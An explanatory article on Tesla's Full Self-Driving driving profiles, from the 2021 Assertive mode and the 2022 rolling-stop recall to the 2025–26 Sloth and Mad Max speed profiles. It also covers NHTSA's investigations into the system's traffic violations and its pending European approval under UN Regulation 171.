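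| Assertive | Smaller | More frequent | Car stays in them | Possible |

None of the descriptions gives a following distance in metres or seconds, so drivers couldn't know how much closer the car would follow in Assertive. Each profile also bundled several behaviours, so anyone who wanted a medium gap had to accept possible rolling stops.

Tesla withdrew version 10.3 almost immediately because of a problem with left turns at traffic lights, and released 10.3.1 a day later with the profiles intact. Zachary Shahan, a Tesla owner, reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021) that he tried all three profiles and noticed few major differences. The clearest was at a right turn where a truck and cones partly blocked the road. On Chill and Average the car got stuck and he had to take over, but on Assertive it drove around them. One owner's few attempts are weak evidence, but they suggest that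 a bolder setting can help a hesitant system complete a manoeuvre it would otherwise fail, which is a separate benefit from saving time.

### The rolling-stop recall

The main source on the recall is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, on 27 January 2022. It covers 53,822 cars, which is every Model S, X, 3 and Y that had FSD Beta, whichever profile the owner had chosen. The car would roll through a junction only if all of these conditions held:

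- The profile settings allowed it.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second).
- The system detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. The form doesn't define "relevant" or "sufficient", or name the profiles that allowed rolling stops. According to Tesla's in-car text, they were Average and Assertive. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2022) mentioned only Assertive, which made rolling stops look like something impatient drivers had asked for, although Average, the middle setting, included them too.

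Sources differ on when the behaviour began. Tesla's form dates it to a software release of 20 October 2020, a year before the profiles existed, and doesn't explain how drivers enabled it in that first year. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey dated it to version 10.3 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2022). The form is probably right, since Tesla had the release records and the release number it gives, 2020.40.4.10, begins with the year.

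NHTSA wrote in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), its letter acknowledging the recall, that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. The software had worked as Tesla intended, which raised the question of whether a deliberate feature could be a defect. Tom Krisher reported for the Associated Press that, in the agency's view, the ban on selling unreasonably risky vehicles covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Neither NHTSA's letter nor Tesla's form includes an estimate of how much the risk rose.

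Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 2,000 owners had the software in the third quarter of 2021, so most of the recalled cars had used it for less than four months. Tesla also didn't report how many rolling stops its cars had made, and zero crashes is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three crashes per that number of stops.

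Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January and agreed to the recall on 20 January. In February it fixed the defect with a free software update sent over the internet. The update's release notes, in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta 10.10*, state that Tesla had disabled rolling stops "in all FSD Profiles". Musk wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issues and that the car had simply slowed to about 2 mph when the way was clear. The recall form gives a limit of 5.6 mph, almost three times that speed, at which a car has nearly eight times the kinetic energy. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners, describes the feature as a safety defect.

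### A driver's habit and a product feature

Defenders of the feature could point out that most human drivers also roll through stop signs. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions and found that about 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled and 5.5% didn't stop at all. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* found that nearly half of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs, although the group chose sites where residents had raised safety concerns.

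Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, argues that rolling through a deserted junction is safe. This is a stronger argument than saying the habit is common, since a common habit can still be dangerous. He notes that many countries use yield signs or roundabouts where the United States uses stop signs, and have better safety records. He adds that a car at this speed can stop in 1.1 feet, so it would hit someone only if the driver wasn't paying attention and the car's perception failed completely, which would be dangerous anywhere.

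The 1.1 feet is the braking distance alone. If the software misses a pedestrian, the human supervisor has to notice and brake, and the car travels another 3.75 metres (about 12 feet) during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A full stop gives both the software and the supervisor more time to look. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that all-way stops often protect children's crossings that have no guard. He asked what would happen if the system decided a child was not "relevant".

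Koopman's other objections concern the difference between a person breaking the law and a product doing so. He told Streetsblog that Tesla was "programming its cars to break laws", even though it knew where the cars were and could look up the local rules. In a remark a reader quotes under Templeton's post, he adds that the feature took the decision to break the law away from the driver, who would still be liable for hitting a cyclist or a child. Templeton agrees that many users didn't know the car could roll through stop signs. But he considers the rolling stop far less dangerous than many of the prototype's other mistakes, and notes that it was the only one Tesla made on purpose.

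Templeton also objects to how the regulator used its power. He argues that NHTSA has never blocked a car because its cruise control can be set to 100 mph, and that every ordinary car will drive through a stop sign unless the driver brakes. The comparison is only partly convincing. A driver using cruise control chooses the speed and can see it on the display, and a driver in an ordinary car knows that she has to brake. In Average mode, the driver had chosen a general style of driving, and the software determined at each junction whether to obey the sign.

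The number of cars also matters, because all the cars in the recall followed the same rule and shared the same software. If that software tended to miss a child standing behind a parked van, many cars would make that mistake, whereas human drivers who roll through stop signs make different mistakes. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop were stricter than those that many human drivers apply. But a full stop takes only a few seconds, and one update could change every car, so there was little reason to accept even a small added risk.

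The recall left open whether a driving system may ever break a traffic law. Stop signs fall under state law, and, as Koopman explained to Streetsblog, NHTSA can call a design unsafe but can't enforce state law. The agency therefore relied on the risk of a crash. Blumenthal and Markey wanted a broader rule against Tesla building features that disobey traffic laws, and they asked the company to list in detail what each profile did. Tesla replied in March, defending the safety of its systems and acknowledging that they need the driver's constant attention, according to a later report in Insurance Journal.

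### From hand-written rules to a learned network

The seven conditions look like a rule a programmer wrote. The 5.6 mph limit, for example, is 2.5 metres per second, a round number that an engineer might choose. The release notes for versions 10.3 and 10.10 also mention acceleration limits and "soft and hard constraints" on slowing down. In a system like this, a profile could work by changing a few numbers, such as the target headway or the lane-change threshold, and engineers could remove a behaviour by switching it off. This is an inference from Tesla's wording, because the company didn't publish the code or the values for each profile.

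Version 12 replaced most of those rules with a system that learned from videos of people driving. Version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. When Musk demonstrated Version 12 in August 2023, he said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). At one junction in the demonstration, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping.

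Imitation learning should produce that behavior if most demonstrators roll through stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data fully stop. That is far below the 24% in Connecticut, perhaps because Tesla measured speed more strictly than a reporter can by eye. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

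The size of that task depends on the data. Suppose a developer wants an ideal imitator to stop fully 99% of the time when only 0.5% of the demonstrations show a full stop. With 199 rolling stops for every full one, each full stop would have to count 199 × 99, or about 19,700, times as much as each rolling stop in training. At Connecticut's rate, the factor would be only about 300. A developer could also discard most of the rolling stops or add a separate penalty. Tesla hasn't said which method it used, but the behaviour had to be removed through training because there was no longer a single function to switch off.

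Tesla released the new network in stages. Version 12 first replaced the code for city streets, according to the release note in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) dates the change on highways to the end of September 2024, so for several months a car could use the learned network in town and the older code on highways.

During that period, owners complained that the profile made little difference. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla to rename and possibly revamp FSD driving profiles* reports that version 12 could pull away quickly and drive assertively even on Chill, and that one owner asked for a gentler "Turtle" mode. Singh, in *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*, likewise found little difference between the modes besides following distance. Shahan and Nedelea had already noticed few differences in 2021 and early 2022,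 when the older code still controlled the car, so the learned network may not be the cause. All of these reports are impressions, since nobody drove the same roads repeatedly in each mode and measured headway or acceleration.

### Assertive becomes Hurry

In October 2024, version 12.5.6 changed the profile names to Chill, Standard and Hurry. Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024) describes Chill as keeping to slower lanes with few lane changes, Standard as driving at normal speed and adjusting to traffic, and Hurry as driving faster and changing lanes more often. The new descriptions omit following distance, which came first in all three of the old ones.

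The same update let drivers set a maximum speed as a percentage above the limit, so a 10% offset allows up to 66 mph on a 60 mph road. Chuck Cook, an owner who tests the software, asked the Tesla engineer Phil Duan how this maximum works with the profiles. According to Cook's account in Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*, the system chooses a speed below the maximum, and Hurry drives closer to it than Chill does. Duan also told him that the new profiles worked only on highways. If so, switching from Chill to Hurry in town would have had no effect. If the same was true earlier that year, it would also explain some of the complaints about city driving.

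None of this shows whether or how the learned network receives a profile. Owners in a forum discussion with Todd Burch suggested three possibilities: the profile could be an extra input to the network, as in the research systems; Tesla could train a separate network for each mode; or conventional code could adjust the network's output. One participant calculated that covering three profiles, a lane-change option and three world regions with separate networks would require at least 18, and thought this impractical. The speed cap looks like a limit set outside the network, but Tesla could have trained the network to stay within it.

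How Tesla implements the profile matters for safety. If the profile is a conditioning label, its effect depends on which demonstrations Tesla tagged as Hurry, and the label could have the same confounding that Zheng and colleagues found in StyleDrive. If conventional code adjusts the output, engineers could state the exact limits of each mode, as they had with the rolling stop. Tesla has published neither the labels nor the limits. A later release note, in Tessie's *Version 2025.44.25.5*, says the profile "now has a stronger impact on behavior", which supports the owners who had found it weak, but it doesn't explain what changed.

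The 2022 recall removed a deliberate feature, but it didn't ensure that the cars always stopped. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars for several faults, which according to PBS included failing to stop completely at stop signs. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall.

The first recall also left the other differences between the profiles in place, so Assertive could still follow more closely, change lanes more often and stay in the passing lane. Tesla has since expanded the choice to five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which led to a federal inquiry. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the current owner's manual, lists Sloth as the default.

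## Tesla's speed profiles from Sloth to Mad Max

In October 2025, Tesla began releasing version 14 of FSD. It soon added two profiles to the existing Chill, Standard and Hurry: Sloth, which is slower than Chill, and Mad Max, which is faster than Hurry. Tesla also removed the driver's control over maximum speed, so the profile now determines how far above the limit the car will go, though the driver is still responsible for any speeding ticket.

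### What each profile changes

Tesla explains in the current owner's manual that the profile determines how quickly the car drives and how often it changes lanes to get past slower traffic. Ali, in *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’*, reproduces the release notes, which add that Sloth chooses lanes more conservatively than Chill. Neither document gives a speed in miles per hour. Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, reports what he saw when he tried four of the profiles in his own Model 3, and the last column of this table comes from him:

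| Profile | Speed, according to Tesla | Lanes, according to Tesla | Speed in Magid's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the limit | More conservative than Chill | Within the limit |
| Chill | Higher than Sloth | Slower lanes, few changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | – | 5 to 10 mph over |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes | 75 mph in a 65 mph zone |
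| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes | Not tested |

Like the 2021 profiles, each of these sets several behaviours together, here speed, lane choice and lane changes. A driver who chooses Sloth to stay within the speed limit must also accept its cautious lane choice, even if they want to pull out around a slow lorry.

The manual still doesn't mention following distance, so an owner can't tell from it whether Mad Max follows more closely than Chill, the difference the driver in front would be most likely to notice.

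Magid also used the Standard profile to drive past a school, after checking that no children were around. The car passed it at 30 mph, even though its screen correctly showed a limit of 20 mph.

Besides the profile, the system uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles" to set the car's speed, according to the manual. Tesla doesn't explain whether that data includes cars that FSD was driving. If it does, cars speeding on Standard today could raise the speed the system later treats as normal on the same road.

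### One control in place of two

In version 13, a driver could choose a profile and also set a maximum speed with the right scroll wheel on the steering wheel. In version 14, the driver uses that wheel to switch between profiles. According to the release notes, there is still a maximum speed that rises with the assertiveness of the profile, but Tesla now sets it and doesn't tell the driver what it is.

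The change is most noticeable when a driver wants a small correction. Suppose the car is doing 38 mph in a 30 mph zone and the driver would prefer 33. She used to be able to set the maximum to 33 with the wheel. Now she can switch to Chill, but it may not settle near 33, and it also prefers slower lanes. Switching can also make the car brake abruptly, as Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, found when going from Mad Max to Hurry in version 14.2.1.

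Version 12.5.6.2 extended the profiles from highways to roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads*. In version 14, they also affect speed on city streets, where driving a few miles per hour over the limit is more likely to matter.

Owners disagree about whether any of the old speed control still works. browncowboy, a poster on a Cybertruck owners' forum, found a setting that still capped the car's speed, but only at 50 mph or higher. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes the remaining setting as a warning that no longer limits speed. The two accounts may be based on different software versions, but neither version of the setting would hold the car to the speed limit in a school zone.

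With a software update at the end of 2025, Tesla changed the default profile from Standard to the more cautious Sloth for new cars and for owners turning on FSD for the first time, Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* reports. The car remembers the driver's last choice, so the new default doesn't slow down owners already using Standard, and it stops applying once a new owner picks another profile.

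### Profiles that change between updates

Because the car remembers the choice, an owner can select Standard once and leave it there, but Tesla can change how Standard drives. Tesla North reports that version 14 made both Chill and Standard more assertive, and version 14.2.1 seemed to Teslarati to cap Hurry at 10 mph over the speed limit on highways. In January 2026, Teslarati posted that Mad Max had at one point driven at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone, although the traffic ahead had pulled well away.

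Owners report the same thing. In *Can We Dictate Speed in FSD*, Dvldogg05 asked other Cybertruck owners whether the settings could control his speed. One replied that each profile has its own offset from the limit, but that the offsets are inconsistent and seem to change with updates. In *55 mph setting in a 45 mph zone*, Edphonse described using FSD for most of a 1,300-mile trip and constantly switching profiles to stay near the limit. On the freeway, Chill's speed varied from 8 mph below the limit the car detected to 2 mph above it.

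Some of this may not be drift, because speed also depends on traffic, maps and the recorded speeds of other Teslas. One profile can therefore behave differently on two roads under the same software. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to drive a fixed route in every profile before and after an update, and record the speeds and following distances. Tesla's release notes are a poor substitute for this test. Version 14.3.13, released in October 2026, had the same notes as the previous version, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). Owners couldn't tell from them whether any profile had changed.

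### The regulator's questions about Mad Max

Tesla added Mad Max in version 14.1.2, shortly after first releasing version 14. Drivers soon reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. On 24 October 2025, NHTSA confirmed that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information (Shepardson, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, Reuters). The agency added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

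Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters. A week earlier, it had shared another user's post that described Mad Max as weaving through traffic at an incredible pace while staying "super smooth". The post recommended the mode for anyone running late but included nothing about how much room the car left other drivers.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced any outcome of these questions by December 2026. Its statement about the driver doesn't rule out a defect, because a driver can be at fault for using a feature that the manufacturer should not have offered. The driver was also legally responsible when NHTSA treated Tesla's rolling stops as a defect in 2022.

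### The wider inquiry into traffic violations

By then NHTSA had opened a much larger investigation of FSD. The investigation, which NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The document lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. Most were complaints from the public. The others came from the media and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order.

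In one of the two most common kinds of incident, the car drove into a junction against a red light. This led to six of the reported crashes, four with injuries. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely and then driven off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In the other kind, the car entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic, sometimes with little notice to the driver.

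NHTSA accepts that the driver must obey the law in a supervised system, but its investigators are asking whether FSD can do something so unexpected that the driver has no real chance to prevent it. This concern applies more to running a red light than to a profile that speeds. When a car stopped at a light pulls away, the driver has perhaps a second or two to react. At a steady 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, the driver can see the speed on the screen the whole time and tap the brake.

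By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, the number of reports had grown to 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under the federal order and 4 media reports. The agency's definition of the suspected defect also includes violations at railway crossings, but not speeding.

Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's questions. In January 2026, the company had 8,313 records left to check by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to prepare detailed answers on only ten incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February, then extended it again just before that date, as Electrek (2026) reported. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its detailed accounts of the crashes.

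According to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese-language overview, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, in early September 2026. The overview counts about 80 reports and no recall. 24/7 Wall St. described the case as active in late October. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, to an engineering analysis, which is a later stage.

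NHTSA is also considering a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October, covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports and no crashes. Robotaxi customers are passengers, so Tesla can't blame an owner for picking the wrong profile.

### Do the crash records show the profile?

None of the original 58 reports could involve Mad Max, because NHTSA had collected them before the profile became available in version 14, although the crashes and Mad Max were in the news in the same month. Some of the later reports could involve the new profiles, but NHTSA does not link any incident to them in either of its two main documents.

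NHTSA's questions wouldn't necessarily produce that information either. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a table with 33 fields for every incident, including the software version, the type of violation and the time between any warning and the violation. None of the fields is for the speed profile. For crashes, the agency also requires a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the violation and covers 14 kinds of event, from the driver's pedal inputs to the system's planned path, but not the speed profile.

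NHTSA might still be able to find out which profile was selected. The agency asked for vehicle logs and recordings of the central display, which shows the profile while FSD is driving, so investigators could read the setting from a recording if one exists.

Even then, they couldn't work out whether a profile was more dangerous without knowing how far people drive in it. NHTSA asked for total miles with FSD on and off, but not for miles in each profile. The type of road matters too. Suppose FSD crashes once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in town, regardless of the profile. If drivers do 90% of their Hurry miles on motorways but only 30% of their Sloth miles there, Hurry would have 0.28 crashes per million miles and Sloth 0.76. Hurry would look almost three times as safe, even though the profile had no effect on crashes.

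Tesla warns in *Article 39*, an account of its safety evidence for Europe, that drivers' choices about when to use FSD can bias comparisons with manual driving. Their choices about when to use each profile can bias comparisons between profiles in the same way.

The public may learn little from future crashes too. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report three more deadly US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, was reportedly on. They found that redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can find out, so blaming or clearing a particular profile would be guesswork.

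### The argument over a maximum speed

The loss of the speed setting annoyed many owners. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, responded on 3 August 2026 that "max speed control is an anti pattern", using a programmer's term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He said Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences" instead. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* collects his post and some of the replies.

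Tesla engineer Phil Duan had made a fuller case in 2024, which Magid quotes. He argued that a set speed is left over from cruise control, where the user picks a target and the car tries to match it. With FSD, the user should only need to give a destination and a style, and the car should work out the right speed. A speed chosen on a motorway doesn't suit a village, and the driver may forget to change it. If Tesla wants the same software to carry passengers who never touch the controls, the software will eventually have to choose the speed itself.

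A fixed cap can also hinder safe driving. In a forum discussion with georgek43, another owner describes a car that needs to change lanes while already at its cap. A vehicle in the next lane is a couple of lengths behind and moving at the same speed. If the car sped up by 2 metres per second (about 4.5 mph) for five seconds, it would gain 10 metres and could change lanes. The cap prevents this, and slowing down to move in behind the other vehicle may take longer or fail.

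This is a drawback, but Tesla could avoid most of it by letting the car exceed the cap briefly while changing lanes. Duan's objection applies more to a target speed than to a maximum speed, because a car with a maximum of 65 mph can still choose 40 in heavy rain.

The owners' best argument is that they are held responsible for the software's mistakes. In July 2026, a police officer in Quebec stopped Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, for driving at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone while he was showing FSD to two friends. He had turned the system on less than two minutes earlier and was using the Standard profile. He accepts responsibility for the ticket, but he used to limit the car to 15 km/h over the speed limit, which would have kept it to about 65 km/h. In his experience, police there usually tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over.

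Lambert's dashcam video shows that FSD was on and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator, but it doesn't show which profile was selected, so readers have to take his word for that. He also doesn't report what speed limit the car had detected. If it had mistaken the road for an 80 zone, an allowance of 15 over the limit would have made things worse, and only an absolute speed cap would have helped. One Australian owner told Elluswamy that incorrect speed zones were his main reason for taking over. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is now building its own maps, partly to fix problems with speed limits.

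Local fines give owners another reason to want an exact maximum speed. One of Lambert's readers lives where a ticket costs much more from 10 mph over the limit than it does from 1 to 9. He could reasonably set a maximum of 5 over and not worry about the higher fine. Standard, which Magid saw driving at 5 to 10 over, could get him either fine.

Drivers also still have to manage their speed with the five profiles. Teslarati's writer changes profile constantly and still worries about tickets on Standard. The owner georgek43 rarely took over from FSD when he could set the speed, and now takes over much more often. These are a few vocal users, and Tesla's data on millions of drives might show the opposite. But if the aim was to reduce how often people have to step in, Tesla could publish those figures from before and after the change.

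One owner replied to Elluswamy that Tesla should start accepting liability for speeding tickets. That would be consistent with Elluswamy's position, because a company that insists on choosing the speed can less easily claim that someone else chose it. For now the law is against the owners. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that blaming the software didn't work for a driver in Colorado, where police released a video of the stop as a warning to others. This is unlikely to change soon, because Tesla doesn't expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars before the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

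The owners have the better case, at least on the speed cap. Tesla could let the car learn what each person likes and still offer a maximum. A cap works the first time someone uses it, whereas a system that learns from corrections has to make a few mistakes first, and any of them could lead to a ticket.

### Learning from the owner, and what Tesla hasn't disclosed

Musk had described the plan a few weeks before Elluswamy did. When an owner complained that FSD left carpool and fast lanes too early, Musk replied that the car would gradually remember what the driver does and adjust to each owner's preferences. The Chinese news report *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了* (赵, 2026) notes that Musk didn't explain the method. Tesla also hadn't said whether two people who share a car would have separate preferences, or whether the learning would happen in the car or on Tesla's computers.

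Corrections are hard to interpret. A driver who brakes at 78 km/h might be worried about the police, a child on the pavement or a rough patch of road, and each reason calls for a different change. In *DriveDNA*, knowing a person's past driving barely helped to predict what they would do next. Corrections should be more informative than ordinary driving, though, because they mark the moments when the driver disagreed with the car. The system could also learn its owner's habit of speeding, and the car would then break the law even if nobody had selected Mad Max.

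How Tesla trains the existing profiles is just as unclear. The owner's manual and the release notes describe some of the information that the system uses to choose a speed on the road, but they leave out the following:

- whether the profile is an input to the driving network or acts on its output
- whether people or programs label drivers' clips by style, and what rule they follow
- whether Mad Max imitates fast human drivers or comes from a reward for making progress
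- the highest speed and the shortest following distance that each profile allows
- how each profile performed in safety tests before its release

If each profile set a hard speed limit, switching from Mad Max to Hurry would lower the limit all at once, which would explain the abrupt braking. The braking is only weak evidence of a hard limit, because a network given a new label could also slow down suddenly.

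NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the system's design, at least as it relates to signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla's answer may never be made public. In the separate investigation of poor visibility, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

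## Tesla's system under European rules

Tesla drivers in Europe can't select Mad Max or any of the other American profiles. They set a maximum speed instead, a control that American owners lost in version 14. Regulation probably explains much of this difference. In the United States, NHTSA usually steps in after a feature has been released, as it did with rolling stops. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a driver-assistance system before customers can use it, and the rules limit some of the choices the system may offer.

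### What a driver may set under UN Regulation 171

The European rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers supervised driver assistance, which it calls "driver control assistance systems".

The functional rules don't mention driving styles, but they regulate speed in detail. The system must work out the speed limit and display it continuously. It must keep the car within a maximum speed, which is either the detected limit or a speed set by the driver. The driver can set a maximum above the detected limit, but the car must show a visual signal when it exceeds the detected limit. The system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country.

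A driver who wants to speed has to choose to do so again whenever the limit falls. Suppose she has set 60 km/h on a 50 km/h road and enters a 30 km/h zone. The system must automatically lower her maximum to 30 km/h, with a sound or vibration unless she has switched those signals off. The 2024 text also bans a default offset, a setting that lets the car exceed every detected limit by some margin. With a 20% offset, the car could do 36 km/h in the new zone without her choosing to speed again.

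The American profiles fit badly with these rules. Each profile's maximum speed is neither the detected limit nor a number the driver chose, and Hurry works much like a standing offset. The American version also lacks the driver-set maximum that the regulation requires. Tesla's European manual doesn't explain why the profiles are missing, but these requirements are a likely reason.

A profile that changed only the following distance would face looser rules. The rules allow a headway setting below two seconds if the car either displays the setting the whole time or tells the driver about it when she first turns the system on during a trip.

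The rules on manoeuvres, such as lane changes and turns, give other road users more protection. A manoeuvre must be predictable and manageable for them. The system may not knowingly ask the driver to confirm a manoeuvre that would make others brake unreasonably or swerve. For manoeuvres the system starts by itself, the 2024 text requires enough notice for the driver to react, but its paragraph for more specific requirements is blank. Later amendments have changed this part of the regulation.

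### Tesla's exemptions and approvals

FSD changes lanes without asking for confirmation and lets the driver take her hands off the wheel, which goes beyond what the regulation allows. Tesla therefore applied through an EU procedure for new technology, Article 39 of the type-approval law. The applicant has to show that the system is at least as safe as one that meets the existing requirements. Tesla asked for five exemptions, which would let the car:

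- start manoeuvres on highways without asking the driver to hold the wheel
- do the same on other roads
- start a manoeuvre even while it is warning the driver to pay attention
- corner harder than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration, which is 3 metres per second squared for cars
- raise its maximum speed above the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic

The third is hard to reconcile with supervision. Tesla supports it by reporting that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of an attention warning. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and a setting that changed lanes more often could add to them.

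The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 for use in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs by the agency. It also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the country since the approval "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, so the figure can't show how often the cars were speeding. For now, Tesla must report to RDW monthly instead of yearly.

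Other EU countries can accept the Dutch approval individually, and nearly a dozen have done so, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Italy is the most populous country to begin a rollout. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population.

Many people expected that vote on 6 October 2026, but it didn't take place. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported beforehand that the committee had set aside only 25 minutes to continue its discussion. The following meeting was then moved from 1 December to 15 December. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, describes a vote on 15 December as possible and gives the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

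Speeding is one of the main points of disagreement. Sweden's Transport Administration wants the EU to reject the system unless Tesla disables the feature that lets the car exceed posted limits (newmobility.news, *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla*, 2026). Germany's transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026).

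If the committee authorises the system, the European Commission must propose matching changes to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects those changes to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology.

### The speed settings in European cars

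Tesla's manual for these cars describes three speed controls. Speed Offset sets the maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected speed limit. Contextual Max Speed lets the system adjust the maximum according to what the cameras detect. The driver can also raise or lower the maximum with the scroll wheel.

None of these changes how the car merges or how closely it follows, except through speed. Tesla seems to have chosen one fairly mild style for everyone. A company representative said the European version falls somewhere between Chill and Standard, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026).

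The speed settings are less mild. Traficom reports that the offset can be as high as 50%, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road, though the car doesn't always drive that fast. Traficom justifies the offset on the grounds that the car may detect a limit that is too low and hold up traffic, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic.

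The first justification is flawed because the offset applies to every limit, including those the car reads correctly. If the car misreads an 80 km/h limit as 60, an offset of a third lets it drive at 80, but the same offset lets it drive at 40 past a school where it has correctly read the limit as 30.

The offset also looks like the standing instruction that the 2024 text bans, but it isn't among the five exemptions Tesla requested. Either a later amendment allows it or the Dutch approval covers it in some other way. Traficom identifies contextual speed as a departure from current law, but compares using the offset to speeding with cruise control in any car.

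ETSC had argued for a stricter design when a UN working party discussed the regulation. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the ETSC representative saw no justification for letting drivers set a speed above the limit, and suggested they press the accelerator instead. Speeding would then take continuous effort. Another speaker objected that more crashes happen when vehicles on the same road travel at different speeds. This concern is valid on a motorway but weaker on a residential street.

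Tesla defends contextual speed with 708 samples from its European test cars, all taken while the car was exceeding the detected limit after the system had raised its maximum speed. In 668 of the 680 samples that remained after slow traffic was excluded, or 98%, the car was going no faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles. But the analysis included only samples with another vehicle ahead or behind, so it excludes empty streets. If the only other vehicle was behind, it may have been matching the Tesla's speed.

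### Tests in Brussels

In July 2026, a Brussels group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists tested FSD over three days and about 400 kilometres. It published its findings on 24 September, with a summary in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested. Its average speed in those cases was 44 km/h, and higher when traffic flowed freely. A collision at 44 km/h is much more likely to kill a pedestrian than one at 30 km/h. In residential zones, where the limit is 20 km/h, the car exceeded it in 42% of cases.

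The car also displayed the wrong limit in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. Often it recognised the 30 sign and then showed the driver 50. The general limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, and only certain major roads have higher limits, according to be.brussels' *Brussels, City 30*.

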